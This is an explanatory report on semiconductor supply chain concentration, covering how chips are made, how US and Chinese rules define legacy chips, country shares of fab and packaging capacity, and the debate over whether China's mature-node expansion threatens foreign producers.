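# Semiconductor supply chain concentration and the strategic importance of legacy chips

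## How chips are made and what counts as a legacy chip

A semiconductor chip is an electronic device, usually built on silicon, that processes or stores data, senses its surroundings or controls electric power. Most chips come from a few places. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Factories in China make a growing share of the older kinds, called legacy or mature-node chips, which go into cars, weapons, appliances and power supplies. Governments in the United States, Europe and Asia now treat dependence on both sources as a strategic problem and have responded with subsidies, tariffs and export controls.

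Estimates of dependence on Chinese legacy chips vary partly because lawmakers, regulators and industry bodies count different chips as legacy. Their reasons are easier to understand with some knowledge of how chips are made.

### From design to package

A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip, such as the one that runs a car's window motor. To make one, engineers decide what the circuit has to do and use design software to produce a layout, a file that gives the shape of every layer of the chip. Elsewhere, a materials company grows a crystal of very pure silicon, slices it into thin discs called wafers and polishes them. The layout and the wafers go to a chip factory, called a fab. Machines there deposit a thin film on the wafer, print a pattern on it with light (lithography), etch away the unwanted material and alter the silicon's electrical properties in chosen spots. They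 repeat this process for many layers, until the wafer carries hundreds or thousands of identical chips.

In the last step, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into chips, encloses each one in a protective case, connects it to the metal contacts that will join it to a circuit board, and tests it. The microcontroller then goes, often through a distributor, to the company that builds the window unit, and from there to the carmaker.

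An integrated device manufacturer, such as Texas Instruments, designs chips and makes them in its own fabs. A fabless company, such as Nvidia, designs and sells chips but pays a foundry to make them. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest foundry. Foundries serving fabless companies took in $181 billion in 2025, according to *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* by the market research firm Yole Group. Packaging is also split between integrated manufacturers' own plants and contract firms. The trade publication I-Connect007 reported that a 2026 industry database lists more than 820 packaging and testing sites worldwide.

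Integrated manufacturers own most of the world's mature-node capacity, but in China foundries own more, about 60 percent in 2023, according to *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chipmakers' trade body, told the US government that integrated manufacturers hold about 86 percent of mature-node capacity in the United States, so fabless companies often have to go abroad to find a factory.

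The division of labour also makes it hard to tell where chips come from. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* draws on a US Commerce Department survey of manufacturers that use chips in their products. It found that a chip's designer is often not its maker, and that frequently nothing visible on the chip identifies the maker.

### Process nodes and types of chip

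A process node is a generation of chip-making technology. The industry names each node in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. A smaller number generally means a newer generation. The number once corresponded roughly to a real length on the chip, such as that of the gate, the part of a transistor that switches the current on and off. It is now closer to a model name, because engineers found ways to improve transistors without shrinking every dimension, most notably by replacing the flat transistor with one whose current-carrying channel stands up like a fin (the FinFET). The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes a node as a set of design rules and manufacturing techniques, and adds that for some types of chip the node does not indicate performance.

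The types differ in what they do with electricity. The examples below come mostly from the Semiconductor Industry Association's list.

| Type | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Calculates with ones and zeros | Processors, microcontrollers, AI accelerators |
| Memory | Stores data | DRAM (working memory), NAND flash (long-term storage) |
| Analogue | Handles signals that vary continuously | Data converters, voltage regulators, radio transceivers |
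| Discrete | Does one job as a single component | Diodes, transistors, rectifiers |

Power chips, which convert, regulate or switch electric power, fall into more than one of the table's categories because a voltage regulator is analogue and a high-voltage transistor is discrete. Sensors and light-emitting chips make up most of the rest. Any of these types can be made with an old or a new process, but logic and memory makers use advanced nodes more often, while makers of the other types mostly use mature ones.

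Analogue chips stay on older processes for reasons of physics as well as cost. A logic transistor only has to distinguish on from off. Halving its length and width lets four fit in the space of one, and each can switch with less energy. An analogue circuit has to preserve the exact size of a voltage, and small transistors are worse at that. Random differences between transistors of the same design grow roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their area, so cutting the area to a quarter doubles the mismatch. Smaller transistors also tolerate only lower voltages, which leaves the signal less room above the noise. Designers can compensate, but often by making the critical transistors large again, which loses the saving in area. The Semiconductor Industry Association points out that several companies make analogue radio chips at 45 to 130 nm for technical and performance reasons.

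Power chips can shrink only so far, because a transistor that blocks hundreds of volts needs enough material to stop the current breaking through, and one that carries a heavy current needs enough area to avoid overheating. They improve largely through new materials. Silicon carbide, a compound of silicon and carbon, lets a device work at higher voltages, frequencies and temperatures than ordinary silicon does. A silicon carbide chip can therefore be new technology even though its features are much larger than a phone processor's, so whether it counts as "legacy" can depend on whether the definition uses feature size or the age of the technology.

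### Competing definitions of "legacy"

The best-known cutoff for legacy chips, 28 nm, comes from the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. Congress defined legacy chips for a fairly narrow purpose, to create an exception to the subsidy's conditions. Under the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* section, a company that accepts a subsidy must promise not to materially expand chip manufacturing in China or certain other countries for ten years, but it may keep its existing legacy fabs there and add new legacy capacity if it mainly serves the local market. Logic chips count as legacy if they belong to the 28 nm generation or older. Congress left the Commerce Department to set the equivalent for memory, analogue chips and packaging, and excluded any chip critical to national security.

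Whatever Commerce called legacy, then, a subsidised company could go on building in China under certain conditions. That gave officials a reason to draw the category tightly. The resulting regulation, *Legacy semiconductor* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, has a separate test for each kind of plant:

- For a plant that makes blank wafers, legacy means silicon wafers up to 8 inches across, or compound wafers (made of a material such as silicon carbide) up to 6 inches.
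- For a fab, it means logic of the 28 nm generation or older, with planar transistors whose gates are at least 28 nm long, along with older memory: DRAM with a half-pitch, or half the spacing of its repeating lines, above 18 nm, and NAND flash with fewer than 128 layers.
- For a packaging plant, it means any chip without advanced three-dimensional packaging, in which the plant stacks chips and joins them directly or through vertical connections.

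Chips that use FinFETs or advanced 3D packaging are not legacy chips, whatever their node. Chips listed as critical to national security are also excluded. That list, reproduced on the customs-information site CustomsMobile, includes radiation-hardened chips, chips for quantum computers and all "compound and wide- and ultra-wide bandgap semiconductors", which include silicon carbide.

Some companies had asked Commerce to loosen the rule by dropping the gate-length test and counting every planar chip of the 28 nm generation as legacy, including improved versions. In *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), NIST's official explanation of the rule, the department acknowledged that gate length and node size can differ, and that at some highly advanced nodes the gate is longer than the node's name implies. It kept the test because a company could otherwise expand in China with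 an upgraded 28 nm process and still call it legacy.

Chinese policy ranks the same technology near the top. Under tax rules that China's State Council issued in 2020, eligible chipmakers at 28 nm or better pay no corporate income tax for ten years. Those between 65 and 28 nm pay none for five years and half the normal rate for the next five (Xu, *Chip R&D receives welcome boost*, *China Daily*, 2020). The tax breaks are larger for more advanced technology, and the government uses them to attract foreign know-how, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's New Semiconductor Policies* (2021). Chinese policies also treat silicon carbide as advanced, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 briefing.

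These approaches classify a new silicon carbide power chip for an electric car differently. By feature size it belongs with the old technology, and the Semiconductor Industry Association mentions silicon carbide as an example of innovation in mature-node chips, but the Commerce Department never counts it as a legacy chip. Companies objected that such chips have wide commercial uses, and one argued that silicon carbide power chips cut carbon emissions. The department replied that compound semiconductors are vital to many sophisticated military applications, and that some of the countries the law targets had identified them as a strategic industry. Yet the US Trade Representative examined silicon carbide wafers as part of the investigation into Chinese legacy chips that it opened in 2024. Commerce's own rule is also ambiguous about wafers. A blank 6-inch silicon carbide wafer meets the rule's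 legacy test for wafer plants, and the exclusion for compound semiconductors covers "semiconductors", which the rule defines as devices. On one reading, the wafer is a legacy product even though the chips built on it are not.

The Commerce Department's definition of a legacy chip depends on packaging as well as process node. A 28 nm logic chip stacked on another with vertical connections through the silicon does not count as legacy, even though its transistors are the same as those in an ordinary 28 nm chip. The department first proposed to exclude every kind of 3D packaging, but it narrowed the exclusion after companies pointed out that stacking two old chips with wire bonds or solder bumps is a decades-old technique that does not provide the bandwidth AI or advanced computing needs. Those simpler stacks therefore remain legacy. In China, the 28 nm process alone would qualify the chip's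 maker for the top tier of tax incentives, regardless of packaging.

Each of these definitions suits its purpose. The Commerce Department considers what an adversary might gain from a technology, and packaging and materials directly affect that. A simple node cutoff is more useful for identifying who makes a chip and who else could, because the age and type of the production line mostly determine this.

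On that broader basis, mature-node chips made up 88 percent of all chips sold in 2023 by volume and 40 percent by value, and mature nodes account for about 60 percent of the world's production capacity, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same figures appear in the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2025 submission, which drew on industry sales statistics and a database of fabs. The sales shares imply that the average legacy chip sold for about one eleventh as much as the average advanced chip. The value share has probably fallen since 2023, given how much the world now spends on AI accelerators.

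Capacity figures are more sensitive to the definition. In *Current- and Future-State Legacy Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity*, a 2024 briefing for the research organisation MITRE, Kirkman, Newell and Brown counted only logic chips at 28 nm and above, excluding analogue, discrete and memory chips, and estimated capacity at about 4.2 million wafers a month. The Semiconductor Industry Association, using a later edition of the same database and a wider definition, put capacity at 8.5 million wafers a month in 2023. China's share is 39 percent on the narrower definition and 33 percent on the wider one.

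### The economics of old fabs

Equipment is the main expense in chip-making. Its owner writes off the cost over several years, but the machines usually keep working long after that. According to CSIS's analysis, most mature-node production takes place in fabs whose equipment has already been written off, so the remaining costs are mainly materials, labour, energy and upkeep. Margins are still much thinner than on advanced chips, because competitors whose equipment is also written off can afford to sell at low prices.

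This puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A new mature-node fab costs far less than a leading-edge one, which at 2 nm costs more than $30 billion according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026). But the owner of a new mature-node fab has to recover the price of new machines from chips that rivals make on old ones. Kirkman and colleagues found that manufacturers outside China generally hesitate to invest in new legacy capacity for this reason. A company may need a subsidy, or customers who will sign long contracts, to make the investment profitable.

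Fabs are also slow to build. The same researchers estimate that a new or converted fab typically takes about two and a half years to go from the start of construction to commercial production, so a company that breaks ground during a shortage may well open after it has ended. Until then, chipmakers can only increase output by using more of their existing fabs' capacity. Fabs normally use 70 to 90 percent of it, depending on the node and on demand. During the pandemic shortage some reached 99 percent, a rate that wears out tools and leaves too little time for maintenance. CSIS reports that some in the industry would like 15 to 20 percent spare supply, though it is not obvious who would pay for it in a low-margin business.

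One fab also cannot easily replace another. The OECD concluded from its database of chip production that a plant set up for analogue or power chips cannot make advanced logic or memory. Analogue, power and mature logic chips are often made in the same fabs, which allows some switching among these older types. But foundries find it difficult to switch a production line quickly, and they and their customers prefer long contracts for a particular chip.

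Buyers add a further delay because they require testing, called qualification, before a chip from a new source can go into their products. This may be a formality for a toy, but a carmaker or medical device manufacturer has to show that the part will survive years of heat, cold and vibration, and may also have to retest the assembled system. The average car in Commerce's survey contains more than 1,700 chips, and one missing chip can hold up the whole vehicle, even if that chip is very cheap.

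Long product lives add to the problem. A car model stays in production for years and needs spare parts for many more, and armed forces keep weapons in service for decades. Manufacturers often prefer to keep buying the same chip rather than redesign and requalify a system around a better one. Demand for a chip can therefore continue after it no longer makes commercial sense to build another factory for it. American chip suppliers told the Bureau of Industry and Security that no other foundry was available for 31 percent of the chips that Chinese-owned foundries made for them. Some had looked outside China and found no foundry willing to take the work, partly because the market offered too little incentive to make those chips elsewhere.

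## Where chips are designed, made and packaged

Chip production has a different leader at almost every stage. American companies earn most of the revenue from chip design, and American, Dutch and Japanese companies build nearly all the chipmaking machines. Taiwan leads in making advanced chips and China in making older ones, while fabs in South Korea have the most capacity for memory. Taiwan and China lead in packaging. How concentrated the supply chain looks depends considerably on the measure used, and some of the most quoted figures are out of date.

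### Design, equipment, materials and packaging

Many of the recent figures appear in Tung's *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a data book by Taiwan's representative to Singapore. Taiwan's government published it partly to argue that the island is indispensable, but most of the numbers come from market researchers. For design software and materials, the table uses older shares, from 2022, published in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) with Boston Consulting Group. All the shares are based on where companies are headquartered.

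| Stage | What the shares measure | Largest shares | Leading companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Revenue of the ten largest fabless companies, 2025 | US 92%, Taiwan 7%, China 1% | Nvidia, Broadcom, Qualcomm, AMD | Tung |
| Design software and licensed circuit designs | Value added, 2022 | US 68%, EU 25% | Synopsys, Cadence | SIA |
| Manufacturing equipment | Revenue of the ten largest suppliers, third quarter of 2025 | US 44%, Netherlands 28%, Japan 24%, China 4% | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research | Tung |
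| Wafers, chemicals and other materials | Value added, 2022 | Taiwan 28%, China 18%, South Korea 18%, Japan 12% | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, GlobalWafers | SIA |
| Contract packaging and testing | Revenue of the ten largest companies, 2024 | Taiwan 54%, China 29%, US 15% | ASE, Amkor, JCET | Tung |

A list of the ten largest chip designers exaggerates the American lead because it leaves out hundreds of smaller companies. Across the whole fabless industry in 2024, American companies had about 69 percent of revenue, Taiwanese companies 17 percent and Chinese companies 12 percent. Nvidia alone had 57 percent of the top ten's revenue in 2025, so the American share now mostly reflects its sales of AI accelerators.

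The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. TSMC, Samsung and Intel depend on these machines for their most advanced chips. China buys far more equipment than it sells. It accounted for 30 percent of the world's spending on chip-making machines in the first quarter of 2026, but Naura, the only Chinese company among the ten largest suppliers, had about 4 percent of the group's combined revenue. Naura is growing fast, and Chinese officials informally require new fabs to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to Tung.

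The national shares for materials also understate how much the industry depends on individual countries. Japan's share is only 12 percent, but four Japanese companies supply about three quarters of the world's high-end photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern in lithography, and nearly all of the photoresist that EUV machines need. China refines most of the world's gallium and has restricted its export.

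Taiwan has been losing market share in contract packaging and testing. It held between 55 and 58 percent from 2011 to 2021, and Taiwan's government-backed Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) forecast 48 percent for 2025. Chinese companies have taken much of the market's growth. When plants are counted by location, including those that chipmakers run for themselves, China had 30 percent of capacity in 2022, Taiwan 28 percent and the United States 3 percent. The American share of contract revenue in the table is five times larger because it all belongs to Amkor, an American company that does most of its packaging in Asia. SIA expects some packaging to spread to Southeast Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe.

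### Leading-edge logic

TSMC took 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), a release from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. Samsung followed with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC with 5.4 percent. TSMC's share was 55 percent in 2022. Demand for AI processors explains most of the rise, and the company's 3, 4 and 5 nm production lines were fully booked.

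The best-known figure about Taiwan dates from 2019, when it had 92 percent of the world's capacity to make logic chips below 10 nm and South Korea had the other 8 percent. At least three more countries have since begun making such chips. Intel reached high-volume production of 3 nm chips in Ireland in late 2025, and it makes chips in Arizona on its 18A process, which competes with other companies' 2 nm processes. TSMC began volume production of 4 nm chips in Arizona at the end of 2024, for customers including Apple and Nvidia. SMIC makes 7 nm chips in China and in 2026 announced mass production on a 5 nm-class process, though at high cost and with many defective chips.

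Intel and Samsung brought 2 nm products to market before TSMC, in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). This is a real change, but an early product is little evidence of high-volume production. TrendForce forecast that at the end of 2025 TSMC would have 69 percent of the three companies' combined capacity at 16 nm and below, Samsung 21 percent and Intel 10 percent.

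TSMC has committed $165 billion to Arizona for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. The second fab should begin making 3 nm chips in the second half of 2027. But more than 90 percent of the company's total capacity was still in Taiwan in late 2025, and Tung expects about 85 percent of its advanced capacity to be there in 2030 and close to 80 percent in 2036. TSMC also develops each new process in Taiwan and starts mass production there. All its advanced packaging plants were in Taiwan at the end of 2025, so AI accelerator wafers made in Arizona may still have to be shipped there for packaging.

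Projections that include other companies show capacity spreading somewhat faster. TrendForce expects Taiwan's share of foundry capacity at 16 nm and below to fall from 68 percent in 2021 to 56 percent in 2030, while the American share rises from 18 to 24 percent. ITRI projects that Taiwan will have 61 percent of capacity for chips between 2 and 6 nm in 2029, followed by the United States with 16 percent, South Korea with 11 percent, Japan with 7 percent, Ireland with 4 percent and China with 1 percent. ITRI assumes every announced fab opens on schedule, but Intel and Samsung have already delayed some of theirs, so Taiwan's actual share could well be higher.

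### Memory and mature nodes

China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States have 87 percent of the world's fab capacity, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape* (2025), the most detailed map of the world's fabs. *The chip landscape* combines two commercial databases with the OECD's own research. It measures capacity by the number of wafers a fab can start each month, converted to 8-inch wafers. A 12-inch wafer counts as 2.25 of these because it has 2.25 times the area.

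| Type of chip | Largest capacity, millions of wafers a month, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Advanced logic (below 20 nm) | Taiwan 1.55, US 0.84, China 0.39 |
| Mature logic (20 nm and above) | China 4.23, Taiwan 2.48, Japan 1.24 |
| Power and discrete | China 6.28, Taiwan 2.42, Japan 1.60 |
| Analogue | China 3.64, Taiwan 2.09, US 1.90 |
| DRAM and NAND flash memory | South Korea 4.58, China 2.37, Japan 2.21 |
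| Specialty memory | Taiwan 1.18, China 0.92, US 0.67 |

These rows do not add up to a country's total. If a fab can make both analogue and power chips, the OECD counts its whole capacity in both rows, even if nearly all its wafers go to one type. The figures are therefore better for ranking countries than for estimating how many chips of each type they make. The researchers also think they have undercounted Chinese capacity, because companies there have little reason to publicise it while other governments complain of a glut.

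Samsung and SK Hynix account for most of South Korea's memory capacity. With the American company Micron, they also supply most high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator. China's CXMT began large-scale production of HBM3, one generation of this memory, in 2026. South Korea's lead in ordinary memory is likely to last, since it has another 2.36 million wafers a month planned or under construction. The United States has 1.71 million also planned or under construction, which would be a large change for a country not now among the top five.

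China leads in all three main mature categories, and Taiwan is second in each. China also plans most of the new capacity for mature logic, at 0.81 million wafers a month, three times the combined total planned by Japan and Germany. Planned analogue capacity is more evenly spread. The United States plans to add 0.64 million wafers a month, slightly more than China's 0.57 million, and Germany is expanding too.

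Projections of China's share of mature-node production in 2030 differ partly because they seem to cover different parts of the industry. The Congressional Research Service cites TrendForce's estimate of 34 percent for 2024 and, using data from the research firm IDC, projects more than 38 percent by 2030. TrendForce's January 2026 projection for 2030 is 53 percent, but it covers only foundries, where China is expanding fastest. The IDC-based projection seems to include chipmakers' own fabs as well, many of which are in Japan, Europe and the United States.

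TrendForce put Taiwan's share of mature-node foundry capacity at 49 percent in 2022 and 42 percent in 2024, which was still more than China's. It expects China to overtake Taiwan by 2027, with 45 percent against 37 percent, as Taiwanese companies invest in advanced nodes and TSMC cuts its mature-node capacity. Forecasts of China's share have tended to rise. An earlier one, in Evertiq's *Taiwan’s foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*, gave China only 39 percent in 2027.

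World mature-node capacity grew by 41.6 percent from 2015 to 2023, from about 6 million to 8.5 million wafers a month, according to SIA's submission to the US Trade Representative. Chinese capacity rose from 1.2 million to 3 million over the same period, which was 72 percent of the world increase. These figures imply annual growth of about 4.4 percent worldwide and 12.1 percent in China. The Congressional Research Service gives the same 41.6 percent figure for 2020 to 2023, but SIA's dates are the right ones. They match the annual growth rate that SIA gives for China elsewhere in the submission, whereas the shorter period would mean that world capacity grew by about 12 percent a year, as fast as China's.

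### An index of concentration

Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares. A market with a single producer scores 100², or 10,000, and one with ten equal producers scores 1,000. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They apply the index to companies, so the threshold is only a rough guide when the shares belong to countries.

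The old split of chips below 10 nm gives an index of 92² + 8² = 8,464 + 64 = 8,528. When figures for smaller producers are missing, the index can still be placed within a range. It is lowest if many countries share the remainder and highest if one country has all of it. In 2024, Taiwan had 42 percent of mature-node foundry capacity and China had 34 percent, which gives 1,764 + 1,156 = 2,920. The other 24 percent can add at most 24², or 576.

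| Capacity | Year | Shares by location | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic below 10 nm | 2019 | Taiwan 92%, South Korea 8% | 8,528 |
| Foundries, 16 nm and below | 2023 | Taiwan 68%, US 12%, South Korea 11%, China 8% | About 4,950 |
| Logic from 2 to 6 nm | 2029, projected | Taiwan 61%, US 16%, South Korea 11%, Japan 7%, Ireland 4%, China 1% | About 4,160 |
| Foundries, mature nodes | 2024 | Taiwan 42%, China 34% | 2,920 to 3,500 |
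| Foundries, mature nodes | 2030, projected | China 53%, Taiwan 26%, US 2% | 3,490 to 3,850 |
| All mature-node fabs | 2023 | China 33%, others smaller | At most 2,440 |

Leading-edge production is still much more concentrated than mature-node production, though far less concentrated than the 2019 figure implies. Some of the drop in measured concentration comes from the wider definition, because a cutoff at 16 nm includes more fabs than one at 10 nm. But ITRI's projection, which covers only the newest generations, is still less than half the 2019 figure.

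Mature-node foundries have about the same concentration index in 2024 and 2030, even though Taiwan and China swap places, because the index depends on the size of the shares and not on who holds them. For a carmaker, the swap would greatly increase exposure to a Chinese export ban and greatly reduce exposure to a war over Taiwan.

The last row of the table uses SIA's count, which includes fabs that chipmakers run for their own products. The United States, Japan and Europe each have between 12 and 15 percent, and all remaining producers, including Taiwan and South Korea, together have 28 percent. Counting Europe and the remaining producers as one country each gives an index of about 2,440, which overstates the true figure. Mature-node production as a whole is therefore moderately spread out, but the part open to outside customers is more concentrated.

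### Location, ownership and revenue

The United States has a much larger share of chip sales than of chipmaking capacity. American companies made $425 billion of the world's $795.6 billion in chip sales in 2025, or 53.4 percent, their highest share since 1984, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026). Only about 10 percent of the world's fab capacity was in the United States in 2022. Sales are counted by where the company is based, so Nvidia's count as American even though TSMC makes its chips, mostly in Taiwan.

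Fabs in China made $31.2 billion worth of chips in 2021, but Chinese companies accounted for only 39 percent of that. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and other foreign owners made the rest. The OECD found that domestic companies now own most of the wafer capacity in China, as they do in each of the other four largest producing economies. The two findings are not directly comparable, because one measures sales value and the other wafer capacity, and the foreign fabs include large memory plants whose chips sell for more than most legacy chips.

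Location is the right measure for risks such as an earthquake or a blockade, which stop the fabs in a place whoever owns them. Ownership matters more for who decides where to invest and which government can put pressure on the company. TSMC's Arizona fabs make chip supply less exposed to events in Taiwan, but they do little to reduce dependence on a Taiwanese company. TrendForce projects that in 2030 Samsung and TSMC will together own half of the advanced capacity in the United States, and Intel 38 percent.

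Shares of revenue and capacity can also move in opposite directions. China's three largest foundries had 9.6 percent of world foundry revenue in 2022 and 8.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, even though Chinese foundries were building mature-node capacity faster than anyone else. Their sales grew, but TSMC's grew faster, because a wafer of AI processors sells for many times as much as a wafer of microcontrollers. Capacity is the more useful measure for a buyer of microcontrollers, since revenue share alone would suggest that China was losing influence in the foundry business.

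TSMC had about 68 percent of the open foundry market in 2025 but 32 percent of all chip manufacturing, which includes fabs that work only for their owners, according to Yole Group. The larger share is the relevant one for a company that needs a foundry, since it cannot send its design to a Texas Instruments or SK Hynix fab. The OECD found from data on the 50 largest manufacturers that China and Taiwan are the only economies where foundries provide more than half of the capacity. Japan has plenty of mature fabs but few foundries, so it can offer such a customer less than its total capacity implies.

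### How far one fab can replace another

The OECD found that fabs cannot readily take over each other's work, even at the same node, which makes national shares matter more. Its example is a power management chip designed for a 40 nm BCD process, which combines precise analogue circuits, digital logic and high-voltage transistors on one piece of silicon. Another foundry's 40 nm line would be counted as equivalent capacity, but if it makes radio chips, it is of little use as a second supplier because it lacks the steps that produce the high-voltage transistors.

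Fabs that make advanced chips are the most specialised. Of the 48 fabs in the OECD's data that can make advanced logic, 96 percent make nothing else, and the same is true of more than 88 percent of the fabs that make DRAM or NAND flash. Older fabs are more varied, and only about a quarter of those that can make mature logic or analogue chips are limited to that one type. Power chips are an exception, because 256 of the 475 fabs that can make them make nothing else. Even a fab that runs several processes cannot make a rival's chip until the designer has adapted the layout to one of them, and the buyer must then qualify the result.

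The available data are too coarse to show how much substitution is possible. Samsung's website lists eleven logic processes between 3 and 180 nm, but one of the two databases the OECD used lists five and the other lists eight. One database records a single feature size for each fab, often the smallest it can make, so a plant that makes chips at 40, 65, 90 and 130 nm may appear only as a 40 nm fab. This overstates capacity at the newer nodes and understates it at the older ones. Neither database consistently records which special processes a fab offers, and neither gives the number of wafers that go through each.

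Advanced packaging, which joins several chips together, ties customers even more tightly to a supplier. Leading foundries increasingly sell fabrication and packaging as a single service. When engineers design a chip for one foundry's process and packaging method, a second fab that can make the right transistors may not help unless a suitable packaging line is also available.

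## Opposing views of China's expansion in legacy chips

Factories in China made 484 billion integrated circuits in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). All sides accept that China's legacy-chip capacity has grown fast with state support, but they disagree about the purpose and likely effects of the expansion. The US government sees it as an attempt to drive foreign producers out of the market and make other countries dependent on China. Several Western analysts think the new fabs will mostly supply Chinese customers who used to import their chips. Chinese accounts generally present the expansion as a defence against American export controls, though at least one scholar has also proposed using it as a weapon.

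### The case that the expansion is a threat

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) set out the official American case in December 2025, at the end of its year-long investigation into Chinese legacy chips. It acted under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that are "unreasonable" and burden American commerce. A practice can be unreasonable in this sense without breaking any international agreement, as the accounting firm EY (2025) explained. The findings in USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) amount to an argument with four premises:

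1. China plans for market share. Over 25 years, its central and local governments have issued more than 100 plans that cover semiconductors, with over 170 numerical targets. The last published market-share target was 56 percent of international sales and 80 percent of domestic sales.
2. The state can make companies pursue these targets. It controls them through ownership, Communist Party appointments and political guidance, and it helps them with finance, protected markets and technology taken from foreign firms.
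3. Chinese companies can reach the targets only by displacing foreign ones, which lose sales, struggle to raise money and invest too little in new capacity.
4. China exploits the dependence that results. It has already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers need.

USTR concluded that China's conduct met the legal test and announced a tariff, initially zero, that will rise in June 2027.

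USTR did not name the plan that contains the 56 and 80 percent targets, and it had not released its full report when it published the notice. The Congressional Research Service also gives an 80 percent domestic target, for 2030. But the roadmap for Made in China 2025, the country's best-known industrial plan, called for Chinese-made chips to meet only 75 percent of domestic demand and 34.2 percent of world demand by 2030, figures the Semiconductor Industry Association quoted to USTR.

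The difference affects how much China would need to sell abroad. In 2023, China accounted for 29 percent of world chip sales. At that share, meeting 75 percent of domestic demand would supply 21.75 percent of the world market (0.75 × 29). The remaining 12.45 points would have to come from the other 71 percent of the market, where Chinese-made chips would need a share of about 18 percent. If China's share of world demand rose to about 46 percent, it could meet both roadmap targets without exporting any chips. USTR's evidence that China wants to dominate foreign markets therefore depends heavily on the 56 percent figure.

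The evidence of subsidies is more detailed. SIA estimates that direct state support exceeds $100 billion, while the Congressional Research Service counts more than $150 billion in announced funding. Much of the money comes from the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which raised about $48 billion across its first two rounds and about the same amount in a third. SIA's figures imply that about half of the first round's investments went to mature-node manufacturing.

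Chinese foundries also invest far more than their sales would normally support. SIA calculated that their capital spending equalled 112 percent of their revenue, compared with 33 percent for foundries elsewhere, excluding TSMC. From 2015 to 2023, China's capacity to make mature-node chips grew more than four times as fast as world demand for these chips, which rose by 2.9 percent a year.

Many people who consider China's expansion in legacy chips dangerous have solar panels in mind. Chinese governments supported more solar factories than the market needed, prices collapsed, and many foreign producers closed, which left China with most of the world's production. SIA lists solar panels with steel, batteries and display screens as industries in which similar policies led to excess capacity, dumping and concentrated supply. *Silverado Written Testimony on USTR's Initiation of Section 301 Investigation*,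 from the Washington policy group Silverado Policy Accelerator, applies the same reasoning to chips. Silverado expects China to install three times as much legacy capacity as any other country between 2024 and 2027, and warns that China could then withhold chips or sell them cheaply enough to take market share from American producers.

Chinese chips seem to be cheaper, but the size of the discount is uncertain. The Semiconductor Industry Association cites a Commerce Department estimate that the median mature-node wafer from a Chinese foundry costs 10 percent less than one made elsewhere. *Encircling the West*, an analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reports discounts of 20 to 40 percent for finished power management chips, microcontrollers and display drivers. Foundries negotiate prices privately, so outsiders can rarely compare the same product from two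 suppliers.

### The case that the threat is overstated

In 2024, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group, made an influential case against alarm over China's expansion in the CSIS analysis *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China*. He disputes that there is a general glut because legacy chips do not form a single market. Fabs are so specialised that a country's total capacity at one node does not show whether any particular chip is in surplus or shortage.

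Triolo also points out that foundries will build most of China's new capacity. Foundries work to order, so he considers them less likely to overproduce than integrated manufacturers, which must predict their own sales. Some spare capacity is useful in any case, because fires, earthquakes and storms regularly interrupt production.

Triolo argues mainly that China's foundries can grow for years by replacing imports, because China still imports most of its chips. He cites an unpublished industry study which projected that, even if companies built every fab they had announced, fabs in China could meet only about 90 percent of domestic demand in 2030, up from 37 percent in 2020. On that projection, China would have no overall surplus to export.

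Solar manufacturers, by contrast, aimed at foreign markets from the start. Chips are also components, usually cheap ones, rather than finished products like solar panels. Triolo thinks a small discount gives manufacturers that buy chips little reason to change suppliers when reliability matters more. He expects the market to split, with Chinese chips gaining share among Chinese manufacturers and foreign manufacturers mostly staying with their existing suppliers. But he accepts that the scale of Chinese subsidies and construction has raised "valid concerns".

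Ebrahimi (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity*, a paper for the French Institute of International Relations. He calculated from the accounts of SMIC, China's largest foundry, that Chinese customers provided 47 percent of its sales in 2017 and 80 percent in 2023. In his view, China is "decoupling from, not flooding" the world market. The accounts also show that SMIC turned towards the home market less sharply than Triolo suggested. Triolo wrote that SMIC had made 60 percent of its output for foreign customers five years earlier, but by Ebrahimi's figures, Chinese customers already accounted for about 59 percent of sales in 2018 and 2019.

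Tim Rühlig, an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies, later defended part of this position in *China's legacy chip buildout* (2025), agreeing that China is mostly meeting real demand. He cites estimates that Europe will need to import at least 8.2 million wafers' worth of chips a year by 2030, even after it builds all its announced fabs. But he thinks Europe could become dangerously dependent on China even without a glut, because no other country is building nearly as much capacity. He therefore prefers investment in other suppliers to broad tariffs, which could raise prices and worsen shortages.

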